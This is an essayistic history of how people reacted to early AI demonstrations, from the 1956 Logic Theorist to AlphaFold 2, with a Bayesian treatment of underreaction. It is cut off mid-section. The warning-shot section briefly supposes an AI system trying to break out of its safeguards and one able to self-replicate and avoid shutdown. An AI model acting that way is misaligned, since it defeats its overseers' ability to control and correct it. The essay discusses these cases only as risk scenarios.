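# Underreaction to Early Demonstrations of AI Capability

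## What it means to underreact to a demonstration

A demonstration is a public result showing that a machine can do something people did not know it could do. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have produced such results repeatedly since the 1950s. Several that historians now count as milestones drew a weak response when they were new, and people still argue about whether that response was an underreaction. To underreact is to change one's beliefs or actions less than the evidence available at the time warranted.

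The standard example is the Dartmouth workshop in the summer of 1956, which gave AI its name. In the usual account, the field's founders saw the first working AI program there and showed little interest. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon came for a few days to present the program, the Logic Theorist, which was designed to prove theorems in symbolic logic. Simon later complained that the others paid it little attention.

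One problem with that version of events is that the program did not yet fully run on any machine. *Executable Archaeology* (Moews and Shrager, 2026) dates the program's first machine proof to August 1956; before that, Newell and Simon tested it by hand. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces Simon's account of one such test, in which his wife, his three children and some graduate students each acted out one component of the program from an index card. Another problem is that the audience may not have been indifferent. John McCarthy, who had the idea for the workshop, called Newell and Simon "the stars of the show" in *The Dartmouth Workshop*.

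### Attention, belief and action

Simon and McCarthy could both be right, because people can react to a result with attention, belief, or action. Attention means noticing the result, belief here means changing one's expectations because of it, and action means changing what one does.

The Logic Theorist probably got a fair amount of attention at Dartmouth, but from very few people. Grace Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* puts daily attendance at three to about eight. It is harder to tell how the program affected people's beliefs. Solomonoff quotes Marvin Minsky, another of the organisers, on his own "surprisingly casual acceptance" of it. Minsky had already sketched a similar search procedure for proving theorems in geometry, and had worked through it by hand in an hour or so. Someone who already thinks a thing is possible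 has little to revise when they see it done. As for action, McCarthy writes in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that people already working on AI "mainly continued their previous approaches". Yet he took the idea of list processing from Newell, Simon and their colleague Cliff Shaw, and it became the basis of his programming language Lisp. These are memories from long afterwards, and McCarthy says he did not check his against any documents, but they are enough to show that "the audience paid little attention" is a poor summary of what happened.

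The same gaps appear in 2026. After a few weeks away from work, Lambert (2026) wrote in *When will average people feel AI's impact?* that many people had heard of the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but "don't know what to make of it". This suggests that people noticed the breach without clearly changing their beliefs, though the evidence comes from one AI researcher's conversations.

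SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog essay, complains that people believe AI is dangerous but don't act on that belief. It discusses an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults by YouGov for Yahoo News, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought it likely that AI would escape human control. Among those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. These numbers are weaker evidence of a gap between belief and action than they look. People lose nothing by telling a pollster that the world may end, and a worried person who keeps using a chatbot is not being inconsistent, because giving it up would do nothing measurable to lower the risk.

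It also matters who is reacting. Researchers in the field, experts in the domain that a result affects (mathematicians, say, or biologists), forecasters, the public, investors and governments can respond differently to the same result. A demonstration might lead researchers to drop their plans within a week while governments do nothing, or it might lift share prices without changing any specialist's mind. Among forecasters, superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) are the most useful group to watch, because anyone can check their past accuracy.

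Groups differ partly because they see different things. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes AI as "underwhelming in daily use" and "terrifying in its trajectory". Someone who uses AI mainly as a better search box has different evidence from someone who reads the laboratories' test results every month, so the two can reasonably hold different beliefs. Ignorance is a better excuse for a weak reaction from a commuter, who isn't expected to follow technical reports, than from a government department responsible for AI, which has a duty to stay informed.

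### How much change the evidence warrants

To call a reaction too small, one has to know how large it should have been. For beliefs, Bayes' rule gives the answer. It is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and it is simplest in odds: the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is then

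*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The starting odds often come from a base rate, the share of comparable past cases in which the hypothesis turned out to be true.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that some capability will arrive within five years. A laboratory then publishes a demonstration that is four times as likely if the capability will arrive in that time as if it will not. Odds of 1 to 9 become 4 to 9, or a probability of 4/13, about 31%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such situations, the capability arrives within five years in 100. Suppose the demonstration appears in 40% of those, or 40 situations. It then appears in 10% of the other 900, or 90 situations. The capability therefore arrives within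 five years in 40 of the 130 situations with the demonstration.

A second observer also starts at 10%, sees the same demonstration, and moves only to 15%. Odds of 15 to 85 are about 1.6 times the starting odds, so this observer has treated evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 as if the ratio were 1.6. The natural way to compare the two is on a logarithmic scale, where successive pieces of independent evidence add up:

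*log 1.59 ÷ log 4 ≈ 0.33*

The second observer has made about a third of the warranted update. The shortfall grows if this continues. After three independent demonstrations of equal strength, the warranted belief is about 88%, but an observer who gives each one a third of its weight has reached only 31%. The scale also measures overreaction. Someone who jumps from 10% to 60% after the first demonstration has moved nearly twice as far on it as the evidence warrants.

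Experimenters can measure this error when they control the evidence. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants saw an AI system succeed or fail at tasks involving grammar, travel and questions about images, and revised their beliefs about its accuracy. The researchers compared each revision with the one that Bayes' rule prescribes, so that a slope of 1 would mean full updating. The slope was 0.52 across 3,430 revisions and 0.47 in a more lenient analysis of 5,670, which means people revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have.

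This is good evidence that people underreact to feedback about AI when the correct answer can be calculated. It is weaker evidence about how people react to a first-of-its-kind result, because there is no agreed likelihood ratio for such a result. The worked example assumed a ratio of 4, and most real disputes about underreaction are about what that ratio should be. The hard part is estimating how probable the demonstration would be if the capability were still far away. If a shortcut that doesn't lead to the capability could have produced the demonstration, the ratio is close to 1 and almost no change of belief is warranted.

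The ratio also depends on the hypothesis. A listener at Dartmouth could have taken the Logic Theorist as strong evidence that computers can work with symbols as well as numbers, but much weaker evidence that human-level AI was near. Anyone who claims that people underreacted should therefore specify which belief should have changed.

Some people have more or less stated their own likelihood ratios in advance. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, an online essay, cites a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock that brought together people who disagreed about AI risk. The sceptics put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, and expected to raise it to 1% if evaluators found an AI system able to replicate itself and avoid shutdown. That update implies a likelihood ratio of about 10, well above the 4 in the worked example, although the essay treats 1% as a disappointing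 answer. If the sceptics are mistaken, the error is more likely to be in the initial 0.1% than in the size of the update.

*What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* reports that the same sceptics expected to respond far less to actual harm. They predicted that a series of escalating incidents that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion in damage would raise their estimate from 0.10% to 0.25%, a factor of about 2.5. So for these people, a test result that hurts nobody would be stronger evidence than a disaster. One possible reason is that they think misuse and accidents on that scale could easily happen in a world where AI never threatens humanity as a whole. These are people's predictions about themselves, and they might behave differently after the real event.

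The outcome does not settle whether someone underreacted. A capability with a 31% chance of arriving on time will still fail to do so in more than two cases out of three. In those cases, an observer who stopped at 15% will look wise, even though they made the same error as when the capability does arrive. Conversely, looking back only at demonstrations that turned out to matter makes every doubter look foolish.

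Judging actions requires a further standard, because the right action depends on costs as well as probabilities. A precaution that costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 5 is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 20%. The observer at 31% should therefore take it, and the observer at 15%, going by that belief, should not. If the precaution would prevent a loss of 50, it is worth taking if the probability is above 2%, so both should take it. The error in belief then doesn't change what the observer should do, but an observer with a perfectly accurate belief who does nothing has still underreacted.

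### Warning shots and fire alarms

A demonstration of ability need not involve any danger, whereas a warning shot is an event that reveals a danger while doing limited harm, early enough for a response. For example, a program that proves a new theorem is only a demonstration, but if an AI system tries to break out of its safeguards and its operators catch it in time, that is a warning shot.

Others define the term differently. AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?* distinguishes a broad sense, which covers any AI-caused event that inspires concern, from a narrow sense that requires disastrous consequences such as mass death. The attempted breakout would count only in the broad sense. An answer in the discussion thread *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios* defines a warning shot by its effect on people, as an event that makes a substantial fraction of governments,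 AI researchers and other relevant actors much more worried about existential risk. The answer acknowledges that a well-written book could meet this definition. A worse problem is that nobody could underreact to a warning shot so defined, since an event that people ignored would not qualify.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* rightly separates the event from the response to it. It lists conditions under which a warning shot would lead to effective action, and making an impression is only one of them. Its example is COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths and had the entire world's attention. The essay argues that societies have since done surprisingly little to protect themselves against the next pandemic.

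A fire alarm, as the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the phrase, is a signal that makes it socially acceptable for everyone to act at once. It need not be strong evidence. Smoke coming from under a door is a better sign of fire than a ringing bell, because most alarms are false. But once the bell rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and nobody looks foolish for walking out. A demonstration, by contrast, can change what people believe and still leave each of them waiting for somebody else to act first. Yudkowsky claims that advanced AI will never come with a fire alarm.

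A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or government has said it will take a stated step. It is meant to get people to debate what a test result would mean before the result exists. Someone still has to run the test, accept the result and take the step.

### Three explanations for a muted response

One explanation for the weak response to early demonstrations is that observers misjudge the evidence and change their beliefs too little. If so, AI capabilities should consistently arrive sooner than they forecast.

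Another possibility is that observers were right to wait, because an impressive result is often a poor guide to what comes next. If so, their forecasts should hold up reasonably well across all demonstrations, including the many that led nowhere and are now largely forgotten.

The remaining explanation is that people notice and change their minds, but the institutions that would have to respond do not. If so, opinion should change well before policy does, and better evidence about AI would do little to close the gap.

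## How theorem-proving and game-playing programs were received, 1956 to 2016

### The Logic Theorist

The Logic Theorist became famous for proving 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell set out to derive mathematics from logic. Nobody at Dartmouth in the summer of 1956 saw that result. Jeff Shrager's *Executable Archaeology* traces it to runs in 1957. That summer, Newell and Simon had a specification, some hand simulations and perhaps a first proof by machine. They had also forecast that the program would prove all of the 60-odd theorems in the chapter, which turned out to be too high.

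The Logic Theorist searched for proofs backwards, from the theorem towards the axioms. To prove a statement B, it could look for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and then try to prove A. To prove "A implies C", it could take a known theorem "A implies B" and then try to prove "B implies C". Each move replaces one problem with another, and because several moves are usually possible, the number of open problems grows quickly. The program limited this growth with heuristics, rules of thumb for dropping lines of search that looked unpromising, but it could also drop the line that contained the proof.

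The easiest theorems needed little search. Theorem 2.01 states that if p implies its own negation, then p is false:

*(p → ¬p) → ¬p*

One of the axioms is (a ∨ a) → a, where ∨ means "or". Putting ¬p in place of a gives (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. *Principia* defines "x implies y" as "not-x or y", so ¬p ∨ ¬p is the same as p → ¬p, which gives the theorem (p → ¬p) → ¬p. Shrager obtained this proof from his reconstruction, which runs a version of the code published in 1963. With a fixed limit on effort, it proved 16 of the 23 theorems he gave it. The seven it failed to prove included theorem 2.14, which lets a logician cancel a double negation.

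Informed people in 1956 disagreed about what computers would be able to do, but many would not have ruled out a program that proved simple theorems. Edmund Berkeley's popular book *Giant Brains* had described ordinary computers as thinking machines in 1949 (*Conjoined Twins*, Communications of the ACM). In 1954, Martin Davis wrote a program that proved theorems in additive arithmetic, though he never published the results (O'Leary, *Principia Mathematica and the Development of Automated Theorem Proving*, 1991). When Newell presented a design for a chess program in March 1955, the commentator Walter Pitts contrasted it with the other speakers' attempts to imitate the nervous system, then added, "It will come to the same thing in the end, no doubt".

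Newell had reacted much more strongly to an earlier demonstration. At a seminar in September 1954, he heard Oliver Selfridge describe a running program that learned to recognise letters and other patterns. Simon (1997), in *Allen Newell*, calls the program "rather primitive", but Newell always called the seminar his "conversion experience" and immediately decided to study thinking by simulating it on computers. He was unusually well prepared. He had already used a calculating machine to print simulated radar maps, so he knew that such machines could handle more than arithmetic. He also had a research problem that needed exactly this kind of tool, while most people who heard about the Logic Theorist two years later were planning other work.

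In January 1956 Simon told a class of students, who were among the first to hear, that he and Newell had invented a thinking machine over Christmas. Edward Feigenbaum, who was in the class, later told the historian Pamela McCorduck that "we all looked blank". Despite this first reaction, Feigenbaum went on to become a leading AI researcher.

McCorduck's history of the field, *Machines Who Think* (1979), concluded that hardly anyone except Newell and Simon sensed the Logic Theorist's long-range significance. Simon admitted to her that the two of them had probably been arrogant at the Dartmouth workshop, and no more willing to listen to the others than the others were to listen to them. Newell claimed there to have already solved many of the problems that the other participants were still considering, which probably made them less receptive. McCarthy says the workshop as a whole fell short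 of his plans mainly because people had arrived with their own research agendas, which may also explain why they carried on as before after learning of the Logic Theorist.

Simon's recollections are also mixed. He complained about the reception at Dartmouth, yet his memoir of Newell says the work became "highly visible and influential," largely because the program ran. Both can be true if the response was slow, and some evidence suggests it was. *The Dartmouth Conference* credits the workshop with drawing engineers' attention to AI at a meeting that September. In the spring of 1958, McCarthy and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that they wanted to start an AI laboratory, and he was enthusiastic. These developments owed something to the workshop and its new name for the field, and it is hard to say how much they owed to the program.

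In a 1957 address, Simon announced that there were now machines "that think, that learn and that create". Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians criticised the speech heavily. The predictions that Simon and Newell published from it in 1958 became notorious.

### Russell and the journal

Simon wrote to Russell on 2 October 1956, enclosing the paper describing the program. Russell answered a month later. The Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 3086* (2004) quotes a sentence from his letter in which he was "quite willing to believe" that a machine could do everything in deductive logic. Simon sent two more papers in September 1957, and Russell replied within two weeks. *BRACERS Record Detail for 80427* (2011), the archives' catalogue entry for that reply, describes him as delighted.

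Russell's best-known comment on the Logic Theorist is that he wished he and Whitehead had known of the possibility before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand". Man Without Qualities' *Principia Mathematica* (2010), a blog post, takes the wording from a biography of Simon. The joke goes well beyond the evidence, because the program had proved only some of the elementary theorems in one early chapter, starting from axioms that Whitehead and Russell chose. If he sincerely meant it as an assessment of what the program could do, he overreacted. His other remark is more informative, because it suggests that he, like Minsky, had little to revise in his views.

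The program also found a shorter and more direct proof of theorem 2.85 than the one in *Principia*. Newell, Shaw and Simon submitted a short article on the proof, with the Logic Theorist as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* states that the journal was "evidently unwilling" to publish a paper with a machine among its authors. The other common account is that the editors saw no value in a new proof of an elementary theorem, and either missed or ignored the fact that a program had found it.

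Without the editors' letter, the disagreement can't be settled, but the second account is easier to believe. History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program* reproduces a later passage in which Simon wrote that the team did not intend to contribute to symbolic logic. They used *Principia* largely because a copy was on his bookshelf, and its system was by then too outmoded for serious work in logic. A logic journal could reasonably decline such a paper, and the rejection would be weak evidence of what its editors thought of computers. If the editors did object to listing the program as a co-author, they had at least noticed what was unusual about the article.

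### Wang's faster method

The best argument for the logicians' indifference came from three programs that the logician Hao Wang wrote on an IBM 704 in the summer of 1958, two years after Dartmouth. He described the results in *Toward Mechanical Mathematics* (1960). The first program proved all of the more than 200 theorems of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "implies", in the first five chapters of *Principia*. The run took about 37 minutes, nearly all of it spent reading the input and printing the output. The proving took less than three minutes.

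The comparison with the Logic Theorist was embarrassing:

| Task | Logic Theorist | Wang's program |
|---|---|---|
| First 52 theorems of chapter 2 | 38 proved | All proved in under 5 minutes |
| Theorem 2.45 | Proved in 12 minutes | Proved in about 3 seconds |
| Theorem 2.31 | Gave up after 23 minutes | Proved in about 6 seconds |

Wang's faster computer accounts for some of the difference in speed. But his method, unlike the Logic Theorist, was also guaranteed to determine whether a theorem holds. It applies fixed rules, each removing one logical connective, until only letters remain and the answer is easy to see.

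Theorem 2.45 shows how this works. It states that if "p or q" is false, then p is false. Wang's program puts what is assumed on the left of an arrow and what might follow from it on the right. The claim is that if everything on the left is true, at least one item on the right is true:

1. ¬(p ∨ q) ⇒ ¬p
2. ⇒ ¬p, p ∨ q
3. p ⇒ p ∨ q
4. p ⇒ p, q

Removing a "not" moves the statement to the other side, which gives lines 2 and 3. An "or" on the right splits into its two parts, which gives line 4. The letter p is now on both sides, so the last line must be true, and therefore the theorem must be too. Some rules replace one line with two, but every new line has fewer connectives than the line it came from. The process therefore always ends with either a proof or a counterexample, and it needs no rules of thumb.

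Newell, Shaw and Simon knew that automatic procedures existed but dismissed them because the one they considered would need thousands of years to prove theorem 2.45. Wang's procedure proved it in less than a quarter of a second of computing time. He wrote that his rivals had taken a butcher's knife to a chicken and failed to kill it, and he thought it unfair to argue for heuristics by comparing them with "a particularly inefficient algorithm".

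His result greatly weakens the Logic Theorist as evidence that computers were beginning to think the way people do. A program with no resemblance to human thought had done the same job much better, so success at the job could not show that a program thought like a person. The result also strengthens the case that computers can do formal logic, so anyone who believed this in 1956 had good reason to believe it more firmly by 1960.

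Wang's result came too late to justify what people thought in 1956, but it built on work that Jacques Herbrand and Gerhard Gentzen had done in the 1930s. Any logician who knew that work had grounds for suspecting that proofs in propositional logic were mechanical, so a logician's indifference to the Logic Theorist could have been justified at the time. This excuse is less convincing for researchers interested in psychology or programming, since the program was a new way of studying both. Popular Science reports that some contemporary critics did engage with the psychological claim, arguing that the program worked by precise trial and error and lacked the guesswork of human reasoning.

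Wang's approach fared better in later years than the Logic Theorist's. Newell and Simon extended their techniques in the General Problem Solver, which they hoped would handle many kinds of problems, but a column in Communications of the ACM describes the results as disappointing. The column also cites the historian Stephanie Dick's finding that later theorem provers were far more capable, used different methods and were not claimed to mirror human thought.

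Wang's work did not attract much attention either. He expected machine proofs of difficult new theorems in the "not too remote future", but he was modest about his own results. The Harvard Crimson's *Mathematician Cites Limits of Computers* covered two lectures in which he called them "slight so far, but better than I expected". By then a newer computer had proved 376 theorems from *Principia* in nine minutes, after Wang had spent seven hours putting them into code. His second program from 1958 had shown that it was harder to pick out the theorems worth proving. He had it generate propositions and keep the interesting theorems. In an hour it tested about 14,000 propositions and kept about 1,000, far too many of which were trivial.

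### Samuel's checkers program

Arthur Samuel of IBM was the other participant at Dartmouth with results from a working program, which played checkers. It looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. It learned by storing positions from earlier games along with its evaluations of them, and by adjusting the weights in its scoring formula as it played, often against itself.

The public and investors were far more interested in Samuel's checkers program than in the Logic Theorist. Samuel showed the program on television in 1956. IBM's president, Thomas Watson, predicted that the demonstration would raise the company's share price by fifteen points, and the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* confirms that it rose by that amount. The rise doesn't prove much, because investors had many other reasons to buy IBM shares in the 1950s. But Watson's prediction does show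 that the head of a large company expected a demonstration of AI to attract attention in the same year as the Dartmouth workshop.

Samuel's checkers program owed its reputation to a game played in 1962. Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman were compiling *Computers and Thought*, the first anthology of AI research, and asked Samuel for the program's best game. He arranged a match with Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, and the program won. IBM's newsletter presented Nealey as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players.

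Nealey was probably neither a checkers master nor a champion. The University of Alberta calls him a "self-proclaimed master" whose tournament results did not support the title. IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve* now puts "checkers master" in quotation marks and describes the later record of Samuel's checkers program against people as mixed. In 1965 the program lost all four games it played by mail against the world champion, W. F. Hellman. The IEEE Computer Society's biography of Samuel still describes Nealey as the reigning Connecticut champion and the fourth-ranked player in the nation.

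In this case the risk was overreaction, because a reader of the newsletter in 1962 would have thought that a computer could beat one of the best checkers players in America. The evidence suggested only that it could beat a good amateur. Expectations did run ahead of the programs. The mathematician Richard Bellman wrote in 1965 that checkers would probably be completely solved within ten years, but it wasn't solved until 2007.

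Samuel's work had a lasting effect on computer design, since IBM added logic instructions at his request and other manufacturers copied them. But according to *The Dartmouth Conference*, IBM was never interested in AI. It tolerated some work in the field, most prominently Samuel's, then turned against it from 1959 until about 1983. If that is right, IBM publicised the Nealey game after deciding not to pursue the research behind it.

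### Deep Blue

Many people regarded chess, rather than checkers, as the real test of a thinking machine. At Dartmouth another IBM researcher, Alex Bernstein, presented an unfinished chess program. McCarthy responded by inventing a technique now known as alpha-beta pruning, which lets a program skip any line of play that one side would never allow because it already has a better option. McCarthy recalls that Bernstein "was unconvinced". The technique became a standard part of chess programs, including the one that beat the world champion four decades later.

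IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in New York in May 1997 by 3½ points to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second on custom chips and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. Kasparov had won their first match in February 1996 by 4 to 2, though he lost the opening game. Chess programs had been getting steadily stronger for decades, so anyone who followed the trend had reason to expect a computer to win eventually, though the year was uncertain.

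Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue drew wide public attention. *Newsweek* put it on its cover as "The Brain's Last Stand", and newspapers around the world reported the result on their front pages. Kasparov suspected that a human had intervened during the second game and asked for a rematch. IBM refused and then retired the machine.

The muted reaction came afterwards, when people interpreted the result. They usually concluded that Deep Blue had won by fast search and was not intelligent in any interesting sense. In 2006, McCarthy observed that chess programs "do not know that they are chess programs" and that their knowledge consists mainly of particular positions. According to *Communications of the ACM*, people more widely came to agree that chess does not require intelligence after all. This is a standard example of the AI effect, the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of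 intelligence once a machine can do it. Some people disagreed at the time, including the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who argued in *The New York Times* that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane flies because it doesn't flap its wings.

The verdict on Deep Blue was more or less correct about what to expect next, though McDermott had a point about the word "thinks". Engineers had built Deep Blue's chips and scoring formula for chess, and neither was much use elsewhere. A person who became certain in May 1997 that computers would dominate chess, and barely changed their expectations for the rest of AI, did not make a serious mistake.

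After a computer's victory in chess, some people underestimated how soon one would win at Go. In July 1997 *The New York Times* ran an article on Go, which the best programs still played poorly. In it the astrophysicist Piet Hut, a keen player, suggested that it might take a hundred years or more for a computer to beat the best humans, but it took less than nineteen. One enthusiast's guess can't establish what experts believed, but it shows that someone could treat the chess victory as having almost no bearing on a similar game.

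### AlphaGo

Fast search worked poorly in Go because a player has around 250 legal moves in a typical position, compared with about 35 in chess, and nobody knew how to write a good formula for scoring a position. AlphaGo, built by Google's subsidiary DeepMind, learned to judge moves and positions from games. Its developers first trained a neural network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it by having it play against versions of itself. They trained another network on those games to estimate who was winning. AlphaGo used the first network to choose which moves to explore and the second to help evaluate the resulting positions, so it could search far fewer positions than Deep Blue.

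Before AlphaGo, specialists expected it to be a long time before a computer could beat a top Go professional. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, suggested in 2014 that it might take another ten years for a computer to do so without a head start. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. DeepMind announced the result in January 2016, together with a match in March against Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players of his generation. Lee predicted that he would win 5–0 or perhaps 4–1, but he lost 4–1.

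It is tempting to file Lee's prediction under underreaction, since he already knew that the program had crushed a professional. But his confidence was a fair reading of the published games. DeepMind's paper rated the October version of AlphaGo at about 3,140 points, and Lee's rating was around 3,500. On the usual formula, the chance that the stronger player wins a game is

*1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))*

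A rating difference of 360 points gave Lee about an 89% chance of winning each game, which made 5–0 and 4–1 the most likely scores over five games. But this calculation doesn't account for the five more months AlphaGo had to improve. Lee and most of the professionals who agreed with him judged how good the program was in October, but they needed to judge how fast it was getting better. Outsiders had little evidence about that, though it was public knowledge that the program could keep learning by playing itself.

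AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol had an enormous audience, especially in East Asia, where Go has far more players and prestige than in the West. South Korea's government responded fastest, announcing two days after the last game that it would spend one trillion won, then about $860 million, on AI over five years. Officials were already working on the plan before the match, which led them to speed it up.

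China is the more famous example. In his book *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee popularised the idea that AlphaGo was the country's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked the United States into expanding its space programme. He wrote that more than 280 million people in China watched AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol. In July 2017 China's State Council published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That month *The New York Times* reported that two professors who had advised the government thought the match had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians.

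The dates only partly support the claim that AlphaGo was a Sputnik moment that made the Chinese government change course. The State Council had already listed AI among its priorities in its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015, three months before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. A three-year plan for AI followed in May 2016, only two months after the match in Seoul, so officials had probably started on it earlier. The 2017 plan came sixteen months after the match, and by then Chinese officials also had the White House's reports on AI to react to. When AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen in May 2017, the authorities restricted live coverage, which would be odd if the event was supposed to rouse the nation. The evidence supports, at most, the claim that AlphaGo sped up a policy China was already adopting and perhaps made it more ambitious.

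The response in the West was calmer. The match was a big story there too, and the White House reports came out in October 2016, but the United States had no national initiative on AI until an executive order in February 2019. This was perhaps partly because American technology companies had moved earlier. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, before it was widely known. In 2016, officials in the United States, China and South Korea could all see that an American company owned the winning system. That gave their governments different reasons to act, so the contrast in their responses is weak evidence that some understood the demonstration better than others.

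The table scores reactions in the first few years after each result. The scores are rough judgements, but "muted" clearly describes the reaction in 1956 better than the reactions in 1997 or 2016, and even in 1956 it is a poor description of the reaction to Samuel's program.

| Case | Attention | Belief | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic Theorist, 1956 | Low: a few researchers, then some engineers | Small change; several people already thought it possible | Low at first; contributed to Lisp by 1958 |
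| Wang's programs, 1958–60 | Low: mainly logicians | Small change; weakened the case for heuristics | Low outside theorem proving |
| Samuel's checkers, 1956–62 | High among the public and investors | Too large a change, for those who trusted the publicity | Mixed: better computers, but IBM turned away from AI |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Very high worldwide | Large change about chess, small about AI | Low: IBM retired the machine |
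| AlphaGo, 2016 | Very high, above all in East Asia | Large change among Go players | High in South Korea and China, lower in the United States |

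## How AlphaFold and GPT-3 were received, 2018 to 2022

After AlphaGo's victory in Seoul in 2016, a film crew recorded DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis telling a colleague, "we can solve protein folding" (recounted in Fortune, 2020). In 2018 many specialists came to see the first public result from AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, as fast but ordinary progress. In 2020 a second version convinced most of them that DeepMind had solved a fifty-year-old problem. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020, also won over many people late, but they changed their minds after trying the same model rather than after seeing an improved one.

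### The protein-folding contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take years, while reading the sequence is easy, so biologists have long wanted to compute the shape from the sequence. In the early 1990s several groups seemed close. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some of their apparent successes may have been "postdiction", because the researchers already knew the structures they were predicting.

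A group led by the biologist John Moult started a contest in 1994 to rule this out. The contest, Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), takes place every two years. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. The organisers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have found, or are about to find, but have not made public. They send out the sequences, and teams usually have three weeks to return predicted shapes. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the real structures without knowing which team made which prediction. The hardest proteins, known as free-modelling targets, have no detectable relative among the known structures, so a team cannot start from a similar shape.

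The main score is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the predicted shape over the real one and check the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. They work out what percentage of these atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the correct place (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre), and take the average:

*GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4*

If the four percentages are 40, 65, 85 and 98, the score is 72. Lupas and colleagues give a rough guide to the scale. A score of 20 is close to random, 50 means the overall fold is right, and 70 means the shape is accurate overall and in its parts. A prediction that scores above 95 is as good as a model built from laboratory data.

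### AlphaFold in 2018

Scores on the hardest targets barely moved for about ten years, then began to rise in the mid-2010s because researchers had found a better way to infer a protein's shape from evolutionary evidence. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so comparing related proteins shows which parts of the chain are probably close together. AlphaFold's neural network used such comparisons to estimate the probability of each possible distance between every pair of amino acids. The program then adjusted the predicted shape to fit those estimates as closely as possible.

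AlphaFold's average score on the hardest targets at the 2018 CASP contest was about 58, up from about 40 for the best team in 2016, according to a blogger's summary, *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13* (automatic-ally, 2018). The summary draws on *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018), by Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist then at Harvard who had also entered the contest. He calculated that the gain was about 1.8 times the recent average. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, improved by almost exactly the average, so AlphaFold's lead equaled nearly one extra contest of progress. AlphaFold was less dominant on individual proteins, giving the best prediction for only about a third of them.

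At least one researcher at the meeting asked AlQuraishi "What just happened?", and he writes that most of the academics he spoke to felt the same. He thought many of them, himself included, had first feared that DeepMind had outsmarted them with some brilliant insight, then felt relieved when its ideas turned out to be close to their own, and finally belittled the result slightly as incremental and a product of its parent company's money. So the result got plenty of attention, and specialists seem to have changed their beliefs sharply at first and then partly changed them back.

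Researchers were right that the ideas behind AlphaFold were familiar. Jinbo Xu, an academic, had published a similar method for predicting distances a few weeks before AlphaFold's 2018 results came out. But this was a poor reason to expect slower progress, because other teams could copy the known ideas and good engineering that had nearly doubled the usual gain. AlQuraishi predicted that academic groups would improve quickly, and they did. Many researchers adopted DeepMind's approach, whatever they had said about its money. By 2020 other teams had passed AlphaFold's 2018 level, and about half of all entrants mentioned deep learning in the summaries of their methods.

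AlQuraishi complained that drug companies had spent virtually nothing on protein structure prediction, despite having more to gain from a solution than Google did, and he expected their executives to ignore AlphaFold's result. The press, by contrast, may have overreacted. An advance of about the same size between the 2014 and 2016 contests had produced few headlines, probably because no famous company was behind it.

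### AlphaFold 2 in 2020

DeepMind's second system, AlphaFold 2, scored a median of 92.4 across all targets. It did best on 88 of 97 targets, by AlQuraishi's count in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020). The scores were so high that one assessor, Nick Grishin, said in August 2020 that the team was either close to solving the problem or had somehow cheated.

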